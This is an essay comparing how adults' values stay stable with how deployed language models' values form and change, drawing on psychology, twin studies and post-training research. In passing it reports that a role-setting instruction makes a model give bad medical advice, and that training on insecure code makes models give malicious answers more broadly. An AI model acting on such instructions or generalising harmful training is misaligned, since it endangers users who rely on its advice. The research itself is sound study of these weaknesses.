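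If the brain's ability to learn new wants faded steadily through later life, the drugs should affect older patients much less. The evidence is mixed. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, studied 470 patients in Luxembourg and found impulse control disorders in 15.4% of those on dopamine agonists and 6.9% of the others. Age at Parkinson's diagnosis made little difference. But *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease* lists younger age among the known risk factors. Even if younger patients are more susceptible, many people in their sixties are affected.

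### New values or unwelcome urges?

A man of sixty-five who gambles away his savings has acquired a new motive, but perhaps not a new value. *Impulse Control Disorders in the Polish Population of Patients with Parkinson's Disease* (Toś, Grażyńska et al., 2023) describes patients as feeling pressing desires and being unable to resist temptation. People don't usually describe their values as temptations. If he hides the losses from his wife because he is ashamed, he probably still cares about her and about being honest, but now has an urge that conflicts with both.

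Some patients may also have been prone to these urges before. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients and 179 other people, found that patients with an impulse control disorder more often had an impulsive personality before the disease or a history of similar problems. *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson and RBD* (Baig, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) found that mood and support from other people affected how severe the behaviour was, and that in many patients it persisted or got worse. So the drug's effect depends partly on the person and their surroundings.

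To Byrnes, values are desires a person thinks of as their own, while urges seem to come from outside, like cravings. He thinks both come ultimately from innate rewards, so the same sort of learning could in principle alter either. But the Parkinson's studies mostly recorded behaviour and symptoms, and did not measure how patients ranked benevolence, security and pleasure before and after treatment. They are strong evidence that reward can still change what people in their sixties want, but much weaker evidence that it can change what they value.

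### People who choose their own rewards

People are partly responsible for how steady their surroundings are. In *Personality Stability*, Donnellan (2019) divides person–environment transactions into active, evocative and reactive ones. A considerate woman may choose to become a nurse, which is an active transaction. Her kindness draws thanks from her patients, which is an evocative one. When a patient is rude, she takes it as a sign of pain rather than an insult, which is a reactive one. Her work then rewards the trait that led her to it. This is an example of the corresponsive principle, which holds that experiences tend to strengthen the traits that led to them.

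Briley and Tucker-Drob retell an example from the psychologist Brent Roberts, in which a professor starts to organise courses more carefully. Students approve, the professor enjoys teaching more and becomes more organised in other parts of life. This explains how a role can first change someone and then keep them the same. Once the professor is as organised as students like, their approval no longer encourages further change, but it would discourage a return to the old ways.

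People also find ways to avoid disapproval. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes describes someone whose friends dislike their interests. The person stops mentioning those interests, sees the friends less, and finds new friends who share them. Powerful people are freer to do this and tend to end up among flatterers, because they prefer such company and because people near them become keen to please. A fifty-year-old manager may therefore hear fewer objections than a trainee, which would help keep the manager's views stable without any loss of plasticity.

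Byrnes suggests that life is a long search that continues well into adulthood. As people move house, change jobs and fall in love, they try different ways of living and keep those that suit the rewards they were born with. If they become more stable as they find what suits them, that stability results from learning. But the search can also end early if, for example, somebody settles at twenty-five among people very like themselves and never finds out that another way of life may have suited them better.

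Heroin use among American soldiers in Vietnam shows how much behavior can depend on surroundings. The sociologist Lee Robins found that about a fifth of enlisted men had been addicted there. Only about 12% of those men became addicted again, even briefly, in the three years after they came home, where heroin was harder to get and they were no longer at war or surrounded by other users. However, most of them were very young, and a heroin addiction is not a settled value.

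The values of the migrants from Russia to Finland moved back towards their starting point while they were still in Finland. This suggests that steady surroundings are not the whole explanation, because if they were, new surroundings should change adults and keep them changed. It is also hard to say which surroundings matter. Briley and Tucker-Drob report that in Turkheimer and Waldron's 2000 review, measured features of people's environments explained less than 5% of the personality differences that twin studies attribute to experiences siblings don't share. The influences may be real but affect each person differently, as when one person thrives under a strict boss and another becomes resentful.

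### What keeps twins the same

Studies of twins can show how much genes and environments each contribute to stability. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. Researchers correlate one twin's score on a trait at the first date with the other twin's score at the second. If genes help to keep people the same, this correlation should be higher for identical twins. In the simplest version of the calculation,

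genetic contribution = 2 × (identical twins' correlation − fraternal twins' correlation)

environmental contribution = a person's own stability − genetic contribution

Suppose one twin's score correlates with the other twin's later score at 0.38 for identical twins and 0.19 for fraternal twins, while people's own earlier and later scores correlate at 0.63. Genes then contribute 0.38 of that 0.63, and the environment contributes the other 0.25. This simple calculation assumes that growing up in the same family doesn't make twins more alike. Most of the studies that Briley and Tucker-Drob used left family effects out of their final models.

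Briley and Tucker-Drob combined 24 studies of 21,057 sibling pairs, ranging in age from infancy to old age. The table shows values from their fitted curves for measurements taken about five and a half years apart. The last column gives the correlation between environmental influences at the two dates, after removing measurement error.

| Age at start | Overall stability | Genetic contribution | Environmental contribution | Stability of environmental influences |
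|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 60 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.88 |

The genetic contribution to stability barely changes after early childhood, so nearly all the increase in stability comes from the environment. Genetic influences become steadier, and their correlation rises from 0.82 at age fifteen to 0.94 at age thirty. But they also account for a smaller share of the differences between people as children grow up, and the two trends roughly cancel out.

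McCrae and Costa's theory correctly predicts that overall stability and genetic stability approach their peaks at about thirty, but it does not predict that the environment drives the increase. Theories that emphasise social roles predict the growing environmental contribution, but some versions also predict that changing circumstances will keep switching genetic influences on and off in adulthood, and there was little sign of that after thirty. An influential 1993 twin study attributed about 80% of stability over ten years to genes. In the newer figures, genes account for little more than half by age sixty.

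Adults may still be learning even if genes contribute strongly to their values. Byrnes argues that people are born with different reward functions, so one person enjoys company more than another throughout life. In the learning rule, that would keep the reward r similar across towns and jobs, and the value v would stay near r even if the learning rate a were large. Genes may also act through the surroundings people choose, since identical twins who both like company will tend to find similar friends.

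The environmental contribution is just as ambiguous. In these models, "environment" includes anything that makes identical twins differ, whether it is still present or long past. One twin might be more anxious than the other at forty because of bullying at twelve, while in another pair the difference might come from one twin's frightening boss. If both differences last five years, both count as environmental stability, even though the first is a lasting effect of the bullying and the second would end if the boss left. Twin studies can't separate these cases, so they can't show whether adults would change in new surroundings.

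These estimates count against the idea that experience has no effect after thirty. If the correlation of 0.69 at thirty continued to fall at the same rate, it would reach 0.5 after about ten years. The same calculation at sixty gives about thirty years. By this estimate, environmental influences on personality keep changing through adulthood, but more and more slowly. The slowing after thirty is less certain, because when Briley and Tucker-Drob fitted straight lines to different age ranges instead of a single curve, the environmental contribution levelled off at thirty.

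These findings are about personality traits and may not hold for values. Agreeableness, the trait closest to concern for others, was slightly less stable than average, and genes accounted for slightly less of its stability, but the differences between traits were trivial.

### Approval from an imagined audience

A person's values could also stay the same because they affect what feels good to that person. Byrnes's main candidate for how this happens is what he calls approval reward, the pleasure of thinking that a friend or someone we admire feels good about us. *Social drives 1* distinguishes it from sympathy reward, which concerns how other people feel in general rather than how they feel about us.

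In Byrnes's account, the admirer doesn't need to be present, because imagining their reaction produces a weaker version of the same reward. He suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day, often without noticing, and that we call the resulting feeling pride. He also thinks this imagined admiration affects which desires people regard as their own. Someone whose friends admire reading will think they really want to read, and blame restlessness when they go for a walk instead. If their friends admired walking, the same person might think of reading as an addiction.

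We can add this to the learning rule. Let e be the level of caring that other people's reactions support, m the level that fits the person's self-image, and s the share of the reward that comes from living up to that image. Then

r = (1 − s)e + s × m

Suppose a woman's concern for strangers is 0.5, her self-image matches it, and she moves to a town that supports 0.8. If s is 0, her concern rises towards 0.8. If s is 0.9, it rises only to r, which is 0.53, however quickly she learns. If a bitter dispute then lowers it to 0.4, ordinary learning raises it again, because behaving coldly doesn't fit how she sees herself. Eventually her self-image may adjust to her new behaviour, and then both will drift towards 0.8. But if her self-image adjusts slowly, she will look much like someone with a very low learning rate.

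Birds offer a simpler example of reward that depends on an internal standard. According to an essay in Asterisk, a young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine cells respond to how close each note comes to the memorised version, so the bird can learn without anyone else's reaction. When it sings to a possible mate, its brain suppresses these signals and the song stops changing. The signals return when it practises alone, so the bird can still learn. This shows that a brain can reward itself for matching a memory, but not that human self-images work in the same way.

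The evidence from people mostly concerns pride. According to the UCSB Center for Evolutionary Psychology, pride evolved to motivate costly acts that others in the group value. In a university news article by Estrada, the psychologist Daniel Sznycer calls it "an internal reward" that draws people towards such acts. If so, people should feel proudest of what their neighbours value most. Sznycer and colleagues found this pattern in small-scale societies, where they asked some people how much they valued various qualities and others how much pride they would feel in having them. The result supports the link between pride and approval, but it can't show that pride keeps anyone's values stable for thirty years, because the participants were imagining cases at a single time.

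The brain mechanism is more speculative. Byrnes attributes approval reward to groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, but says that as far as he knows, nobody has identified the cells that would mark another person as friend or enemy.

Approval reward could also make values less stable. In Byrnes's account, people imagine the reactions of those they like or admire, and whom they admire changes. He gives the example of thirteen-year-olds who copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore their parents' generation. An adult who makes new friends should gradually start to imagine their reactions instead of the old friends'. Approval reward would then keep values stable only while the person kept admiring the same people. Many older adults may do so, and some still want to live up to a grandfather who died forty years ago.

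Self-image can explain why migrants' values might drift back after a move, and why survey answers so often return to a baseline. It explains less well why many adults came to support same-sex marriage. Some of them had presumably been proud of opposing it, which should have made them less likely to change. Perhaps they changed because the people whose approval they imagined had changed their minds first.

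## How closely does a settled adult resemble a deployed AI model?

A language model can get approval too, but a user's thanks normally don't change its weights. Steven Byrnes regards this as a basic difference between brains and today's language models, since brains have no separate training phase and the same learning process runs throughout life. He writes that a person without that process would have complete anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories.

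In one of his examples, from economics, someone who has learned that demand usually falls when prices rise reads that many studies find no job losses from a minimum wage. They may work out a subtler view that fits both, and build on it for years. A language model can also reconcile the two ideas, but this changes its weights only during training. When the model is in use, only the temporary activity inside the network changes.

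Beren Millidge sees more similarity between people and language models. Millidge thinks people learn most of their values as concepts, largely through language, and the brain then attaches reward to them. Much of this happens by association, so someone who keeps hearing thrift praised alongside things they already consider good will come to think well of it, even if saving money has never given them pleasure. Millidge doesn't think this stops at any age, because every part of the brain keeps learning and no part holds a fixed list of values that is protected from change.

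Millidge and Byrnes both expect adults' values to stay changeable, but they disagree about what changes them. Millidge argued that innate rewards do little to guide people once they are fed and safe, so culture guides them instead. Byrnes replied that impressing one's friends is as basic a reward as eating when hungry, so a well-fed person still has plenty of reward to learn from. Millidge agreed that status is directly rewarding and that innate rewards shape adult values significantly, but added that culture determines what earns status.

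Byrnes and Millidge also had different AI systems in mind. Byrnes expects future systems to learn from reward while in use, as people do. He said that if language models with ordinary training turned out to be enough, he would agree with Millidge and probably stop studying the brain's reward circuits.

One remark by Byrnes suggests that people resemble deployed models more closely. He wrote that his social drives and circumstances led him to value integrity, but that the value now motivates him somewhat even when he is certain nobody will find out. That could mean that a value can last after the rewards that created it stop. But on his later account of approval, imagining an admirer would still give him a small reward, so the example doesn't settle whether the value could last without any reward.

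### How deep reward reaches

A later online discussion raised the possibility that reward changes people less thoroughly than training changes a network. Developers train networks using backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error in the output. If something like a desire deep in the network helped produce a bad answer, the weights behind it change immediately. According to this argument, a brain cell learns only from nearby cells, so when a person's joke falls flat, the habit of telling such jokes may weaken while the wish to be admired does not.

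A small calculation shows how much this could explain. It models a habit, the plan behind it and the value behind the plan. Each time the same bad experience happens, the habit moves 30% of the way toward the lesson of that experience. The plan moves 30% of the way toward where the habit was before the experience, and the value moves 30% of the way toward where the plan was.

| Repetitions | Change in the habit | Change in the value |
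|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% |
| 3 | 66% | 3% |
| 10 | 97% | 62% |
| 20 | over 99% | 96% |

If learning works like this, and nothing fades between repetitions, a single event will hardly affect an adult's values, but something that happens every working day would affect them within a month. Shallow learning is therefore a reasonable explanation for why one unpleasant evening doesn't change anyone's values, but it doesn't explain well why twenty years in new surroundings might leave them unchanged.

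Another participant objected that if deep learning in the brain needs so many repetitions, people should need more examples than language models do, yet they need far fewer. The reply was that attention makes people's thoughts and wishes act on one another, which could let people learn even from rare events. Important events were already an exception in the argument, because people replay them in memory and so get the repetitions. A humiliation would therefore cause a deeper change than a mild frown. A third participant recalled that engineers who want a network to keep learning often confine each change to part of it, so that new lessons don't erase old ones. Perhaps the brain does the same, and adults can keep learning for decades partly because most lessons don't change them very deeply. All of this is speculative.

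### What stays fixed after release

Companies disclose little about how often they update their models, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Between updates, a model's weights stay the same, but other things that affect its answers change.

One is the context, the text the model is working from, including the conversation so far and any attached documents. It can be very long. Transformer cites an older Google model that could take in about 25 novels at once. An instruction in the context can change the model's tone, its role and even the values it expresses, but the next conversation starts without it. Stored memory lasts longer. A note that the user is a vegetarian can affect recipes for years. If someone deletes the note, the model will suggest beef recipes again, because its weights haven't changed.

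People have temporary memory as well. Byrnes thinks that even remembering a stranger's name for a minute involves changes in the connections between brain cells. A commenter objected that the sedative Rohypnol stops people from forming lasting memories but lets them remember a name for a few minutes. Byrnes was mildly surprised but didn't change his mind. If the commenter is right, some of what people pick up in a conversation is more like a model's context than its weights.

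The main obstacle to letting models keep learning after deployment is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before. People forget too, but usually gradually. To limit this, developers can mix old training material with the new, or freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones. In early 2026, Lawfare reported that computer scientists had not yet made learning after deployment robust enough for the leading language models.

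Some research systems do learn this way. Google's Titans design has a small memory module that changes its weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Google's Nested Learning design combines weights that change quickly with others that change slowly. That resembles one reading of the evidence on adults, in which people's opinions about welfare change within months of losing a job while their concern for others barely changes. But according to Transformer, the model built on Nested Learning had at most 1.3 billion weights, a tiny fraction of the estimated size of a leading model.

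Two examples from November 2026 go further, showing that learning need not stop at release. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, comments on work by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, whose language model can adjust its own weights. They gave it a deliberately damaged version of itself to repair, and larger models did better at this. NYU Center for Data Science's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a system for robots that adapts while it plans, such as when an object weighs less than expected. But repairing damage and adjusting to an object's weight are very different from changing values, and Downes still describes language models as normally frozen after training.

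Among products, the coding tool Cursor comes closest to lifelong learning from reward. Cursor says it updates its Composer model every five hours, each time using billions of tokens (pieces of words) from users' sessions. An earlier model, which suggests code as people type, learned from whether they accepted its suggestions, in rounds of up to two hours. Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them 28% more often. Rewards from use changed the model's behavior, but it is unclear whether they changed anything like a value, because accepting a line of code has little to do with right and wrong.

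### Varying around a baseline

A deployed model rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. Suppose a model's weights give it a 70% chance of supporting a policy and a 30% chance of opposing it. Two separate answers will then match with a probability of

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

whether a minute or ten years passes between them. This is the settled dispositions model of survey answers in its purest form, with a baseline that never moves and shocks that vanish at once. Adults' answers also mostly vary around a baseline, but over decades their correlations drift downwards, and some of the changes last.

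The model's baseline holds only for a given context, and it can change a great deal between contexts. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI compared two models after equal amounts of reinforcement learning. For one of them, 5% of the training rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They placed different instructions before conversations about health and mental health and scored the answers, with higher scores for better behaviour.

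| Instruction before the conversation | Ordinary training | With beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Act as a bad medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Give disallowed mental health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Act as a careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

A short instruction cut the ordinary model's score by more than half. It didn't change the model's weights, just as playing a heartless doctor doesn't make an actor heartless. But few adults would start giving real patients bad advice because someone read them a paragraph asking for it. Millidge argued in 2023 that nothing in a language model protects a consistent identity, so it follows whatever its context suggests. The last column shows that training can reduce this weakness considerably, though it doesn't remove it.

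A model's expressed values vary less over time than an adult's, but more across situations. Habits, reputation and memory of recent events keep an adult consistent from one conversation to the next, whereas a model starts each conversation with only its weights and whatever text the software supplies.

### When a model's values form

Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of text. They then shape how it answers through post-training. This often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training follows, teaching it to favour some answers over others.

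*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested small Llama and Qwen models repeatedly during post-training to see when their values form. The models answered 550 questions on eleven topics, such as abortion and immigration, five times each, and another model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. These stances are closer to attitudes than to what psychologists call values.

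Most of the change in the model's answers came early in training. When a Llama model was trained on real chatbot conversations, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, almost entirely in the first 9% of supervised fine-tuning. The same model gave more supportive answers on immigration when it was trained on a different dataset, in which 67% of the relevant examples were supportive. Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the answers much less. Bhatia and colleagues call these later changes minimal, which is a little strong, since two of the three methods raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.20 and 0.27.

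In 2026, Google DeepMind found a similar pattern in much larger models. Its researchers gave early versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning and compared them with the released versions, which had also been through the later training stages. The early and released versions behaved much alike on moral dilemmas, harmful requests and opportunities to cheat at programming tasks. The researchers had not expected this, and they don't claim it holds for other companies' models.

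This looks like a set of impressionable years followed by a settled adulthood, but the model could still change a great deal. Bhatia and colleagues tested why the later training did so little. In the popular datasets, the preferred and rejected answers mostly differed in style, such as length or tone, and took much the same position. The researchers therefore used another language model to write 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite positions. When they trained on these pairs and marked the supportive answers as preferred, a common method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised supportive answers on immigration by 0.53. The model had changed little under the usual training because the paired answers differed so little in position, and an adult's values may likewise stay stable because their surroundings do.

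Another method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), left the answers almost where they were even with the contrasting pairs. It penalises the model for moving away from its earlier self:

training score = reward − β × distance from the earlier model

A large β (beta) keeps the model close to where it began, whatever behaviour is rewarded, while a smaller β lets it move further. The penalty works much like a self-image that makes it rewarding for a person to go on as before, except that the developer chooses the penalty's strength.

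### Can later training undo earlier training?

If supervised fine-tuning has so much influence because it comes early, it should have less when it comes late. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested this with 200 American survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. They trained eleven copies of a Llama model on different mixtures of the two parties' answers, and measured

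agreement score = Democratic answers ÷ (Democratic answers + Republican answers)

After the first round of supervised fine-tuning, the copies' scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. When the examples in a second round were roughly balanced, every copy returned to 0.5, with hardly any trace of the first round. That amounts to a learning rate close to 1 late in training, so the model had no formative period whose effects later examples couldn't undo.

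Other methods preserved more of what the copies had learned before. After DPO on balanced data, the copies stayed close to their starting scores, and the most one-sided ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach 0.5. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, some copies couldn't reach 0.5 with any mixture of answers.

The likely reason is that GRPO trains a model by comparing the rewards of several answers the model produces. Liu and colleagues point out that if most of those answers are the same, the rewards differ less and the model has less to learn from. Suppose the Republican answer would earn more reward, but the model gives it only once in a thousand tries and training samples eight answers to each question. The chance that at least one of the eight is Republican is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. Otherwise, there is no Republican answer to reward. The model is like the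 woman in Byrnes's example who never takes cocaine and so never learns to want it, although the model's weights could still change.

A preference that holds under one kind of pressure may change under another. Liu and colleagues tried several ways of flipping the models' answers. The table shows the share of answers that flipped under one intervention during use, which they call an override, and under the stronger of two changes to the weights.

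| Preference after first stage | Preference after final stage | Flipped by override | Flipped by changing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 58% | 27% |
| Neutral | Democratic | 39% | 29% |
| Neutral | Republican | 10% | 36% |
| Republican | Republican | 2% | 20% |

Models that had leaned Republican in both stages were the hardest to change. This resembles the finding that people's attitudes are firmer on issues they have held views about for longer. But the groups were broad, so the models in the last row may also have had more extreme preferences than those in the row above, which alone would make them harder to change. The third row is perhaps more relevant to adults. Those models mostly resisted the override but changed more than a third of their answers when their weights changed. Similarly, a fifty-year-old who never gives way in an argument might change after years in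 different circumstances.

Older research did find something like critical periods in neural networks. In 2019, Alessandro Achille and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on blurred pictures, then switched to sharp ones. If the switch came too late, the networks never fully recovered, much like Hubel and Wiesel's kittens. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed that networks can also lose plasticity with long use. After about 2,000 successive image tasks, an ordinary network learned new tasks little better than a much simpler network did. Resetting a few rarely used units at a time prevented the loss.

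Language models don't seem to settle in quite this way. Jacob Springer and colleagues found in 2025 that very long initial training can make a language model perform worse after fine-tuning, but they traced the problem to weights that had become more sensitive to change rather than more resistant to it. This finding and the second round of fine-tuning in the 2026 experiments make it hard to argue that a released language model is stable because it has lost the ability to learn.

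### Narrow lessons and broad changes

New training can also change a model more broadly than new circumstances seem to change an adult. Researchers found that a model trained to write insecure code began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues later found the same effect under many other conditions, including reinforcement learning (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2026). By contrast, the Americans who lost their jobs changed their views on welfare spending but not on global warming or cultural values.

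The difference could arise because reward changes a brain less deeply than it changes a model. But the comparison is uneven, because the models learned to do something harmful, while the unemployed people had only had bad luck. People who spend years deceiving customers for a living might change more broadly, as the models did.

Earlier training affects how far the damage spreads. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models to give bad medical advice, one that had already been through reinforcement learning on beneficial traits and one that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. Their scores on a test of health answers fell by similar amounts, 0.31 and 0.35. On general questions about how an AI should behave, the first model's score fell by only 0.07, while the second's fell by 0.46. The first model learned to give bad medical advice but generalised much less from it, which is closer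 to how adults seem to respond. The focus on beneficial traits may not be the reason, since a large amount of any reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

### Between releases and across them

How closely a settled adult resembles a deployed model depends partly on what counts as the model. A single set of weights has a learning rate of exactly zero between updates, and no adult is known to be that fixed. But if the model includes its updated versions, it can change much faster than an adult. Suppose each update closes half the gap between the model's present disposition and the one that the new training supports. If the disposition starts at 0.5 and the new training supports 0.8, it reaches 0.65 after one update and about 0.73 after two. A developer could make both updates in a year, whereas an adult with a learning rate of 0.01 per year would need sixty-nine years to get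 from 0.5 to 0.65.

Some updates replace a model instead of changing it. If a company trains a new model from scratch and gives it the old product's name, the product's answers may shift even though the old model's weights haven't changed. This is more like cohort replacement, where a population's values shift as younger people replace older ones, than like an adult's values changing.

Adults also have more influence over their own retraining, since they choose many of the friends and jobs that reward them. A model normally has no influence over what its developer trains it on next. Cursor's models are a partial exception, because users react to what the current model suggests, so its behaviour helps determine the feedback it learns from. If programmers' tastes stay steady, such a model could eventually look settled while its weights still changed several times a day. It would then be closer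 than a frozen model to the adult who has kept learning but has little left to learn.

Nobody knows whether a model that learned from use for years would keep its original values. In another online discussion, one participant expected that it would not, because the original training would make up a shrinking share of everything it had learned. If each year of use added a tenth as much training as the model began with, the original share would fall to half after ten years and a third after twenty. Another participant replied that people interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which often strengthens those values, and that developers could keep training the model in good character. The shares alone also don't show how much the model's values would change, since new experience that supports the old values would not weaken them.

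The effects of later experience are much easier to isolate in models than in settled adults. The eleven copies in Liu and colleagues' experiment began as the same network, so any later difference between them came from their training. Researchers cannot make identical copies of an adult and place them in environments that reward different things.
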